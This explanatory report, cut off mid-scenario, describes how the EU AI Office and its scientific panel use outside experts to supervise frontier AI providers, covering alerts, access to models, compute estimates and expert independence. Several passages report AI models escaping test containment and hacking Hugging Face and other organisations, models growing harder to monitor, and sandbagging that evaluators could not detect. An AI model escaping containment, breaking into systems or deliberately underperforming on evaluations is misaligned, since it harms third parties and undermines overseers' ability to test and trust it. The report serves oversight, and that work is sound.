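# How regulators use university and civil-society experts to supervise frontier AI companies

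## What supervisors of frontier AI need from outside experts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them are called providers in European law and usually developers in American statutes. These companies publish safety policies and test results, and public bodies in Europe, the United States and Britain now check some of what they publish. Few of those bodies employ enough specialists to do this alone. They turn to university centres, including groups at Stanford and Berkeley, and to non-profit research organisations for people who can judge whether a test was sound or a safeguard would work.

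### Who does the supervising

In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises frontier AI companies. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists it as the sole authority over providers of general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harms such as serious cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but for a year the Office could do little more than talk to the companies.

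The EU AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how they work. The Office first demands documents from the provider. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel (60 independent experts who advise the Office) sends a formal alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. It can then require the provider to fix problems and, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

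The Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to the Mondaq article, some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations of the models.

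In the United States, the states carry out this kind of supervision. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. In November 2026, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) treats the act and similar laws in California and Illinois as a de facto national standard.

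Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models but have no power to fine. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with companies. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Five fields of expertise

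Even if a provider fills in every form truthfully, the supervisor may still be unsure whether the model is safe enough to sell. To judge that, the supervisor needs knowledge of risk management, model evaluation, red teaming, alignment and compute.

Risk management means bringing the likelihood and severity of harm down to an acceptable level. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide it into five stages: planning, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable; identifying what could go wrong; analysing how likely and how bad it would be; evaluating the result against the criteria set during planning; and mitigation. A safety report may show that a model stayed below a risk threshold, but the company chose that threshold, so the supervisor has to ask whether it is the right one. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus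 that would settle the question, and they note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They also distinguish problems that nobody yet knows how to solve from those that persist because companies have not applied what the field already knows. This distinction matters to a regulator, who can order a company to apply existing knowledge but not to discover a solution.

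A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The score alone doesn't show whether someone else would get the same result if they reran the company's test. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, gave AP the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct. An agent can make the right booking but also make a huge mistake along the way, and only the full record of its steps would show the mistake. The supervisor therefore needs someone who knows which records to demand and how to read them.

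Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix the weakness. A supervisor wants to know how long the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker from outside the company. If the company reports that its own testers found no way through, that shows only that those testers failed in the time they had, so the supervisor needs people outside the company to try as well.

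Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. The difficult question is whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, since a company's test report covers only behaviour under test. This question matters in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on safety incidents. It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

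Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which models carry the heaviest duties, so the supervisor needs to know how much compute a given model took. The supervisor has to look for this in training logs and data-centre records, because using the finished model reveals little about it. Judging whether those records are plausible takes some experience. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

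### Why the AI Office lacks these people

The European Commission recognises that it lacks expertise. Its recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which has a September deadline, invites applications from specialists in all five fields: risk management, model evaluations, red teaming, alignment and AI hardware. The Commission estimates that it will have about 40 contract posts in 2027, across technical, legal and operational profiles, and only if the budget allows.

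Published staff counts for the AI Office differ because they cover different units. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. If the Commission fills all 40 open posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units.

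Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff at the EU AI Office. These posts are in "function group IV" of the EU's scale for contract staff. Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists basic monthly pay in this group as starting at €4,449 in the lowest grade and €8,250 in the highest. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) places a new recruit with ten years' experience at grade 14, which works out at roughly €60,000 a year before allowances. EU staff pay little tax on this, and it would be a good salary in most sectors. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

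Hiring rules narrow the field further. Applicants must be EU citizens who know two EU languages, and the initial contract runs for one year, with extensions up to six. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that hiring was so slow that candidates took other jobs while they waited, and that there was an unwritten aim to balance staff across the 27 EU nationalities. AISI, by contrast, can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

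Virkkunen described most of the Office's safety unit as technically trained, particularly in cybersecurity, and early recruits came from Oxford, Google and AISI. But about 40 people cannot cover five fields in depth for every major provider while also running investigations. Hiring outsiders does not end the shortage. Christoph judges the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models to be even thinner than the Office's own staff, and the Office is competing for them with the companies it supervises.

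### Who the outsiders are, and what they do

A university centre can offer scholars with secure posts and the freedom to publish, and it has lawyers, statisticians and policy researchers nearby. It tends to work slowly and to lack early access to models and large-scale computing power. Academics often depend on corporate partnerships for compute, and Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that this shapes which questions they ask.

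Non-profit evaluators have more of the practical skill. METR, the best-known example, gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and publishes its findings. It receives compute credits from the companies it works with and keeps its access only as long as they agree.

Advocacy groups know the law and the politics, and they can criticise a company or a regulator without risking a testing contract. SaferAI was among the organisations that urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, said the groups wanted the message on record before the first decisions (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Such groups seldom see confidential information, and a supervisor has to take into account the position they already hold.

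Commercial auditors have staff and confidentiality procedures, and they are used to checking clients against a written standard, but the standard for frontier models is still immature. The client also usually pays the auditor, and as AP points out, AI companies can limit evaluation firms' access and do without their evaluations.

The categories of expert overlap. Ziosi and colleagues' survey of risk management has contributors from Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley, and from SaferAI and The Future Society, two groups that campaign for stricter enforcement. An institution's name is therefore a poor guide to how independent its advice will be on a particular job.

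Outside experts do very different jobs. The lightest is giving advice, which the EU now gets from its scientific panel and from an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil-society groups. Experts may also draft the rules, turning a vague statutory duty into steps that a company can follow. They may test a model on the state's behalf, and their results can then support an order or a fine and have to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers. Others publish measurements that nobody in government requested, which supervisors use or ignore.

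To investigate an incident, an expert has to reconstruct what happened from records that the company holds. The law may be of limited help in getting them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times finding that it was unclear whether the AI Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An investigator whom the company lets in voluntarily might therefore see more than the regulator has a clear right to demand.

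Combining these jobs can cause problems, because someone who drafted a rule and later tests a company against it is partly assessing their own work.

### Degrees of access

How much outside experts can find out depends on the access the company gives them. Access can be through an application programming interface (API), which lets an outsider's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. It can also include the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently.

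| Access | What an expert can do | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Try to get round the safeguards by hand, as any customer could | Unreleased models; the filters around the model |
| Ordinary programming interface | Run thousands of automated tests and repeat them | The model's behaviour without the provider's filters |
| Extended interface | Test before release, with some safeguards off, or with fuller logs of the model's steps | The model's internal workings |
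| Weights | Run, alter and examine the model directly | The training history and the company's decisions |
| Internal records and staff | Check training logs, compute use and incident files; question employees | Whatever nobody recorded or the company holds back |

More access of one kind does not bring the others. A researcher who downloads the weights of a freely published model may learn nothing about how its developer trained it. An assessor working inside the company may read incident files for weeks without ever handling the weights. The access experts need depends on the question they are trying to answer. A red team can start with the public product. Studying Kapoor's flight-booking problem requires logs of every step, and prompting a model will not establish how much compute went into training it.

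On paper, the AI Office can get much of what this table lists. It can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) notes that it may interview company staff during an investigation. Outsiders working independently are in a much weaker position. Hatheway writes that organisations without a relationship with the AI companies often cannot get full access to models and training data.

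Four questions make it possible to compare one arrangement with another:

1. What did the supervisor or company ask the experts to do? A request for general advice and a request to test one model against one legal duty produce very different evidence.
2. What could the experts see? A clean result from somebody with only an ordinary programming interface leaves open what they would have found in the logs.
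3. Who paid them? The answer includes free computing power and early access as well as fees, since a company can withdraw any of these after an unwelcome finding.
4. Who had to respond? An evaluation for the AI Office can lead to an order or a fine, whereas a company is generally free to ignore an academic paper.

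## The European Union's scientific panel

The scientific panel is the AI Office's standing source of outside expertise. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for it, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out who may sit on it and how it works. The panel's 60 members advise the Office on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. They can also send the Office a formal warning about a particular model, called a qualified alert, and ask the Office to obtain documents from a provider.

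The panel cannot order a company to do anything or demand documents in its own name. It has to ask the AI Office to get whatever it wants from a provider. The national authorities that police AI products in each member state can also call on panel members, but they must apply through the Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary, taking into account how much work the panel can handle.

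### Who the members are and what binds them

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience and a proven record of scientific impact, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission announced the experts it had chosen on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

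Most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Three members work at one Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more used to work there, according to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The members nominated one of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has served as executive director of The Future Society, one of the groups that asked the EU to verify providers' claims about compute. Panel members Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave co-founded Apollo Research and FAR.AI respectively, both of which test frontier models. A few members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, helped write the EU's Code of Practice for these models.

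Panel members sit in a personal capacity and represent neither an employer nor a government. Throughout their term, they may not work for any AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including any arising from the circumstances of close relatives. The panel's Secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, publishes these declarations.

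The ban covers only the term of office, so it does not exclude people who once worked for a provider, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. This is probably sensible, since people who have worked inside a frontier company know what records it keeps and how it makes decisions. The harder case is a member whose employer has an agreement with a provider. Evaluation organisations often need such agreements to see a model before release. The ban concerns the expert's own employment and contracts, so an employer's agreement would presumably belong in the declaration of interests. The Secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, would then decide whether the agreement matters for a given task.

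The Commission pays panel members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, and only when they serve as rapporteur (the person who leads a task and drafts the result) or as a contributor who assists. For other panel activities, it reimburses travel. A member who gathers evidence for an alert that the Office did not request is therefore not paid for that work. Members with university salaries can still do it, but the pay rules favour the Office's priorities over the members'.

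The rules contain much less about panel members' closeness to the Commission. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's chief scientific adviser, was still listed as a panel member when the Commission updated its page on 5 November. The AI Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone, but a person in both positions could vote for an alert and then advise the Office on how to respond.

### How a qualified alert works

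Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. For example, several members might start one because they believe a model on sale in Europe can break into corporate networks far more reliably than its provider's safety report suggests.

The panel first needs one of two legal grounds under Article 90, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It must have reason to suspect either that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The hacking case would fit the first ground. The second is useful mainly when a provider has not accepted that its model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

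An alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The panel can add more detailed procedures for alerts to its own rules. The Commission, after consulting the chair, may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for any of the panel's tasks. If at least three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair may ask the Secretariat to organise one. Because the Secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, a hearing is better suited to a general question about cyber risk than to a suspicion about one company.

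The panel then votes on the alert, which needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60. Because the Regulation counts members rather than votes cast, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules may provide for a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, members who did not reply would no longer hold up an alert.

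The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. If the Office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it, so a decision can take considerably longer.

If the Office acts on the alert, it can request documents from the provider, evaluate the model or require changes, backed by the sanctions described earlier. The Commission can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which would require the provider to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Before using its powers, the Office informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Secretariat, after consulting the panel's chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures, which keeps the panel involved after its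 warning.

The Office can also close the alert. The Regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons, even though it must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the publication requirement does not explicitly mention alerts. So 31 experts could warn the Office about a model, and the Office could drop the matter without the public hearing of it. In practice, officials would hesitate to ignore a majority of the experts the Commission chose, but mainly for political and reputational reasons rather than because of the Regulation.

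### Asking for a provider's documents

The members in the hacking example may need the provider's test logs to persuade 30 colleagues. Article 91 allows the panel to ask the Commission to request documents or information from a provider. Only the rapporteur for a panel task can ask the Commission to do this, and at least a third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise it.

The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the material and that the request covers no more than the task needs. This is hard for an outside expert, who may know that logs of a certain kind must exist but not what the company calls them, how much they contain or which part is relevant. Members who have worked with frontier companies are likely to write better requests, which is one practical reason to have them on the panel.

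The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete request to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It must take account of the company's trade secrets. It may refuse, but it must tell the panel why. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions, so national governments would at least notice a pattern of refusals.

If the Office agrees, the Commission sends the request to the provider. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the material the provider sends, for a limited time and over a secure system. Before they see it, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will keep it safe. The Office can still withhold the material at this stage if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

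These limits are understandable, because giving all 60 members access would create an attractive target for anyone trying to steal a company's secrets. But they are poorly suited to the vote on an alert. Only three members may read the logs and at least 31 must support the warning, so most of those voting would have to rely on whatever their three colleagues were free to tell them.

### A classification example

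Some of the panel's advice concerns whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category at all. The Act presumes that it does if the total compute used for training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). When a provider has not published the figure, an outsider can estimate it with a common rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed to pass the token through the model (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

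Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. A model of that size reaches the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, so it would exceed it even if the estimate of the training data is far too high, and no scientific panel is needed to establish that.

Estimating training compute is harder if the model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active for any one token, the formula should use 40 billion, and the result falls to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. Someone who knows the model's advertised size but not the active share cannot tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

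The calculation also leaves out anything after the main training run. Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Each token the model generates and learns from takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to produce it and six to train on it. The smaller model in this example would need about 20 trillion such tokens to make up the missing 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the developer's records would show whether it had used that many.

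The formula also has smaller omissions, including much of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to those before it. This compute grows with the length of the text. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the Act's recitals include in the total. An expert therefore has to judge which computations contributed to the finished model. Few would count an abandoned experiment that contributed nothing to it, but a larger model that generated much of the training data is harder to exclude.

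Even an exact measurement of training compute does not settle a model's classification. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Act's criteria for that decision include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. A small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one may be nearly as capable on some tasks with far less training compute. Showing this requires evaluation results, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough to support a legal decision. The Commission needs the panel for this kind of work, and it recruited members in several fields, including compute measurement.

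### The dispute over national quotas

The Regulation calls for one to three panel members from each EU member state and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from it qualifies, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. Nationals of the 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of 60.

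*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) objected to these quotas before the Commission had chosen anyone. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who wanted a much larger AI Office, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He blamed the member states, which had to approve the Regulation and used that power to press for national seats. He argued that the study of advanced AI is young and that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus might not each have someone ready for the job. The call had attracted hundreds of applicants, and he wanted the Commission to use the exception and pick the strongest specialists, above all people who had worked outside the leading companies to uncover the capabilities and risks of models. He wrote that earlier EU expert groups had consisted of AI generalists, with mixed results.

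There is a decent case for the quotas too. The panel serves national authorities as well as the AI Office, and a government may find it easier to accept the withdrawal of a popular product if its own nationals contributed to the advice. Without quotas, a few large countries and a few famous universities could fill most of the seats. In Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a panel member from Sapienza University in Rome, described the panel's purpose as using scientific capacity from across the continent.

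The Commission's list of members shows how the rules worked out.

| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
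| None | Liechtenstein | 0 |
| From outside the EU and EEA | Canada, United Kingdom and United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

The minimum of one member per country could have decided at most 16 seats, because countries with two or three members would have been represented anyway. One of those 16 seats belongs to the panel's chair, Ó hÉigeartaigh, the only Irish member, and it would be hard to argue that he is there just to fill a quota. The quotas also did not keep out the kind of evaluator Zenner had in mind, since Hobbhahn and Gleave are both members.

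The four-fifths rule may have had more effect. People from outside the EU and EEA hold 11 of the 12 seats open to them. The Commission therefore seems to have wanted almost as many as the rule allowed, though it might not have appointed more without the rule. Zenner counted Switzerland with the EU and EEA countries, but under the Regulation the Swiss member holds one of the 12 seats.

Nationality is also a loose guide to where somebody works. Of the three Italians, only Quattrociocchi works in Italy, while Abate is at Oxford and Lorenzo Pacchiardi at Cambridge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of three researchers who count as non-EU experts because they hold Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese nationality. Because the rule is based on nationality, the Commission could look for a Maltese or Croatian specialist anywhere in the world, which answers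 part of Zenner's objection. But this weakens the case for quotas by about as much, since an Italian professor in Oxford may be an excellent adviser but does little to build up expertise in Rome.

None of this shows whether all 60 members know frontier models well. That may not matter much for most tasks, because a rapporteur and two contributors do the work and the Commission can choose the three people best suited to it. It matters more when the panel votes, because a generalist's vote counts as much as a specialist's towards the 31 needed for an alert, and a member who cannot judge the evidence may be harder to persuade.

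### The Advisory Forum

The Commission announced a second advisory body, the Advisory Forum, on the same day as the panel. The forum has 174 members, chosen from over 700 applications, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea*. They come from universities, civil society and companies, including start-ups. CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists five organisations with permanent places: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

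The Forum advises on the whole AI Act, including technical standards and the practical difficulties of complying with it. Its members can represent an industry or a cause, so the panel's ban on working for a provider would not suit it. Companies that have to follow a rule are often the first to notice that it cannot work as written. But a company should not decide whether to raise the alarm about its own model, and the Act gives the Forum no power to send qualified alerts or to ask for a provider's documents.

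At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected one co-chair for its non-commercial members and one for its commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. They are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës came to explain the panel's work. The Forum's members then split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, subjects on which the Office may want their advice.

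### The panel's first six months

The panel's first urgent business arose from incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. According to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the two companies told the Commission about their cases before the public heard of them. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on such losses of control, on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why) and on recursive self-improvement (in which AI systems help to build more capable successors).

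Commissioner Virkkunen convened the meeting. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned in her speech incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations that evaluate models. The incidents at these organisations should worry a supervisor that plans to rely on outside testers, since a dangerous model can escape from a non-profit's computers as well as from a company's.

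After the meeting, members helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent its new questions on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press.

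Punto Informatico also attributes questions about external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use to the panel's advice. Those subjects closely match the requests the Office had sent to the largest companies in August, well before the special meeting. The Commission credits the panel only with questions about the loss-of-control incidents. It has not said whether 20 members authorised a formal request under Article 91 or whether members only suggested questions for the Office to send. A formal request is meant to give the rapporteur and contributors access to the companies' answers, whereas members who only suggested questions may depend on the Office to share those answers.

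The companies might also argue that the Act's exemption for testing before release covers these break-ins. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Office will not apply the rules to testing as such, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the companies' reading prevailed, the panel could still warn the Office about an unreleased model, but the Office might have no power to act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as the first test of the EU's rules.

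The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and where it needed scientific help, and invited them to propose topics of their own. They spent the afternoon working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission published an account of the meeting two days later, nearly a quarter of the way through the members' first term, and mentioned no completed opinion or qualified alert.

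## Experts who test models for the European Commission

A qualified alert can lead the AI Office to test a model, and Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to do the testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the access a provider must give, the choice of experts and the provider's right to object to them. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Office gained its enforcement powers.

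### When the Commission can test a model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a provider is meeting its duties, but only if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert, without having to request documents first. In either case, it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's consent. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards.

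The questions the Office sent to companies in August and November belong to the stage before a compliance evaluation. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can move on to testing. The public might not hear about the testing, because the Regulation does not require the Commission to announce that an evaluation has begun.

The Office can do some testing itself. In July 2025, it and two other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

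### What access it can demand

A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The Act mentions only programming interfaces and other "appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Regulation specifies that the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

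Experts need access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. An ordinary programming interface may not be enough, for example, to find out whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a submission by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cites METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to sandbagging and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

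Deeper access also requires more resources from everyone involved. According to the European Commission, researchers at the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre describe a trade-off in which some tests give better insight into a risk but need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection, which may decide whether a test is feasible at all. Suppose an expert wants an AI agent to attempt 500 hacking tasks 20 times each, and each attempt uses 300,000 tokens:

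500 × 20 × 300,000 = 3 billion tokens

The test would take nearly two years over one connection at 50 tokens a second. To finish in ten days, the expert would need about 3,500 tokens a second, or 70 such connections at once. A provider could make the test useless by applying its usage limits for ordinary customers, even without refusing access. The Regulation therefore forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

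The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Uuk points out that a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour. It could also collect the test questions and train its next model on them, which would spoil them for future use. But logs also help people to notice an escape like those of the summer and to reconstruct it afterwards. If the provider's logging is switched off, the expert would need to keep equally good records, which the Regulation does not explicitly require.

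### From test results to an order

If the results point to an infringement, the Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine. It first sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can hire outside technical experts, and the Commission normally lets a limited number of them read its unredacted file, provided they do not share the contents with the provider. If the findings mention an evaluator's report, the provider itself receives a version without the confidential parts. Specialists on the company's side are therefore likely to examine the evaluator's methods in detail.

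The Commission can act before any of this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can then keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning a finding that appears sound at first sight. An evaluator's early results could support such an order before the provider's experts have examined them.

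### How the Commission chooses the experts

The Commission has four ways to find an expert. It can publish an open call, or use such a call to build a standing list and pick from it later without another competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and it can buy the service through public procurement. The panel is probably the quickest source after an alert, but the Regulation does not forbid a member who voted for the alert from then testing the model, which would mean checking their own suspicion.

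Whichever route the Commission uses, the expert must meet the same criteria as a panel member: expertise, independence from AI providers and the ability to work objectively. To judge independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also look back at least 12 months for contracts with any provider, including those whose models are not under investigation. Previous evaluation work for the Commission is another factor, but the Regulation does not specify whether it counts for or against a candidate.

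Experts must declare their interests and promise to keep the provider's information confidential. EU treaty rules on professional secrecy also apply, even after the job ends.

A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that an expert does not meet the criteria. This is not a veto, and the Regulation does not suspend the evaluation while officials consider the objection. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point. It may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence. (The clause on objections refers to the wrong paragraph, 4 instead of 5, which a provider's lawyers will no doubt notice.)

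A provider that fails to get an expert removed can still raise its objection in court. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a recent pharmaceuticals case in which such a challenge succeeded. The argument seems at least as strong for an expert whose test results support a fine. The Commission therefore has good reason to be stricter about independence than the Regulation requires.

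### A laboratory with a recent company contract

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. The best-qualified team available is a university laboratory. The model's provider paid the laboratory for a study of AI-written malware that ended eight months ago.

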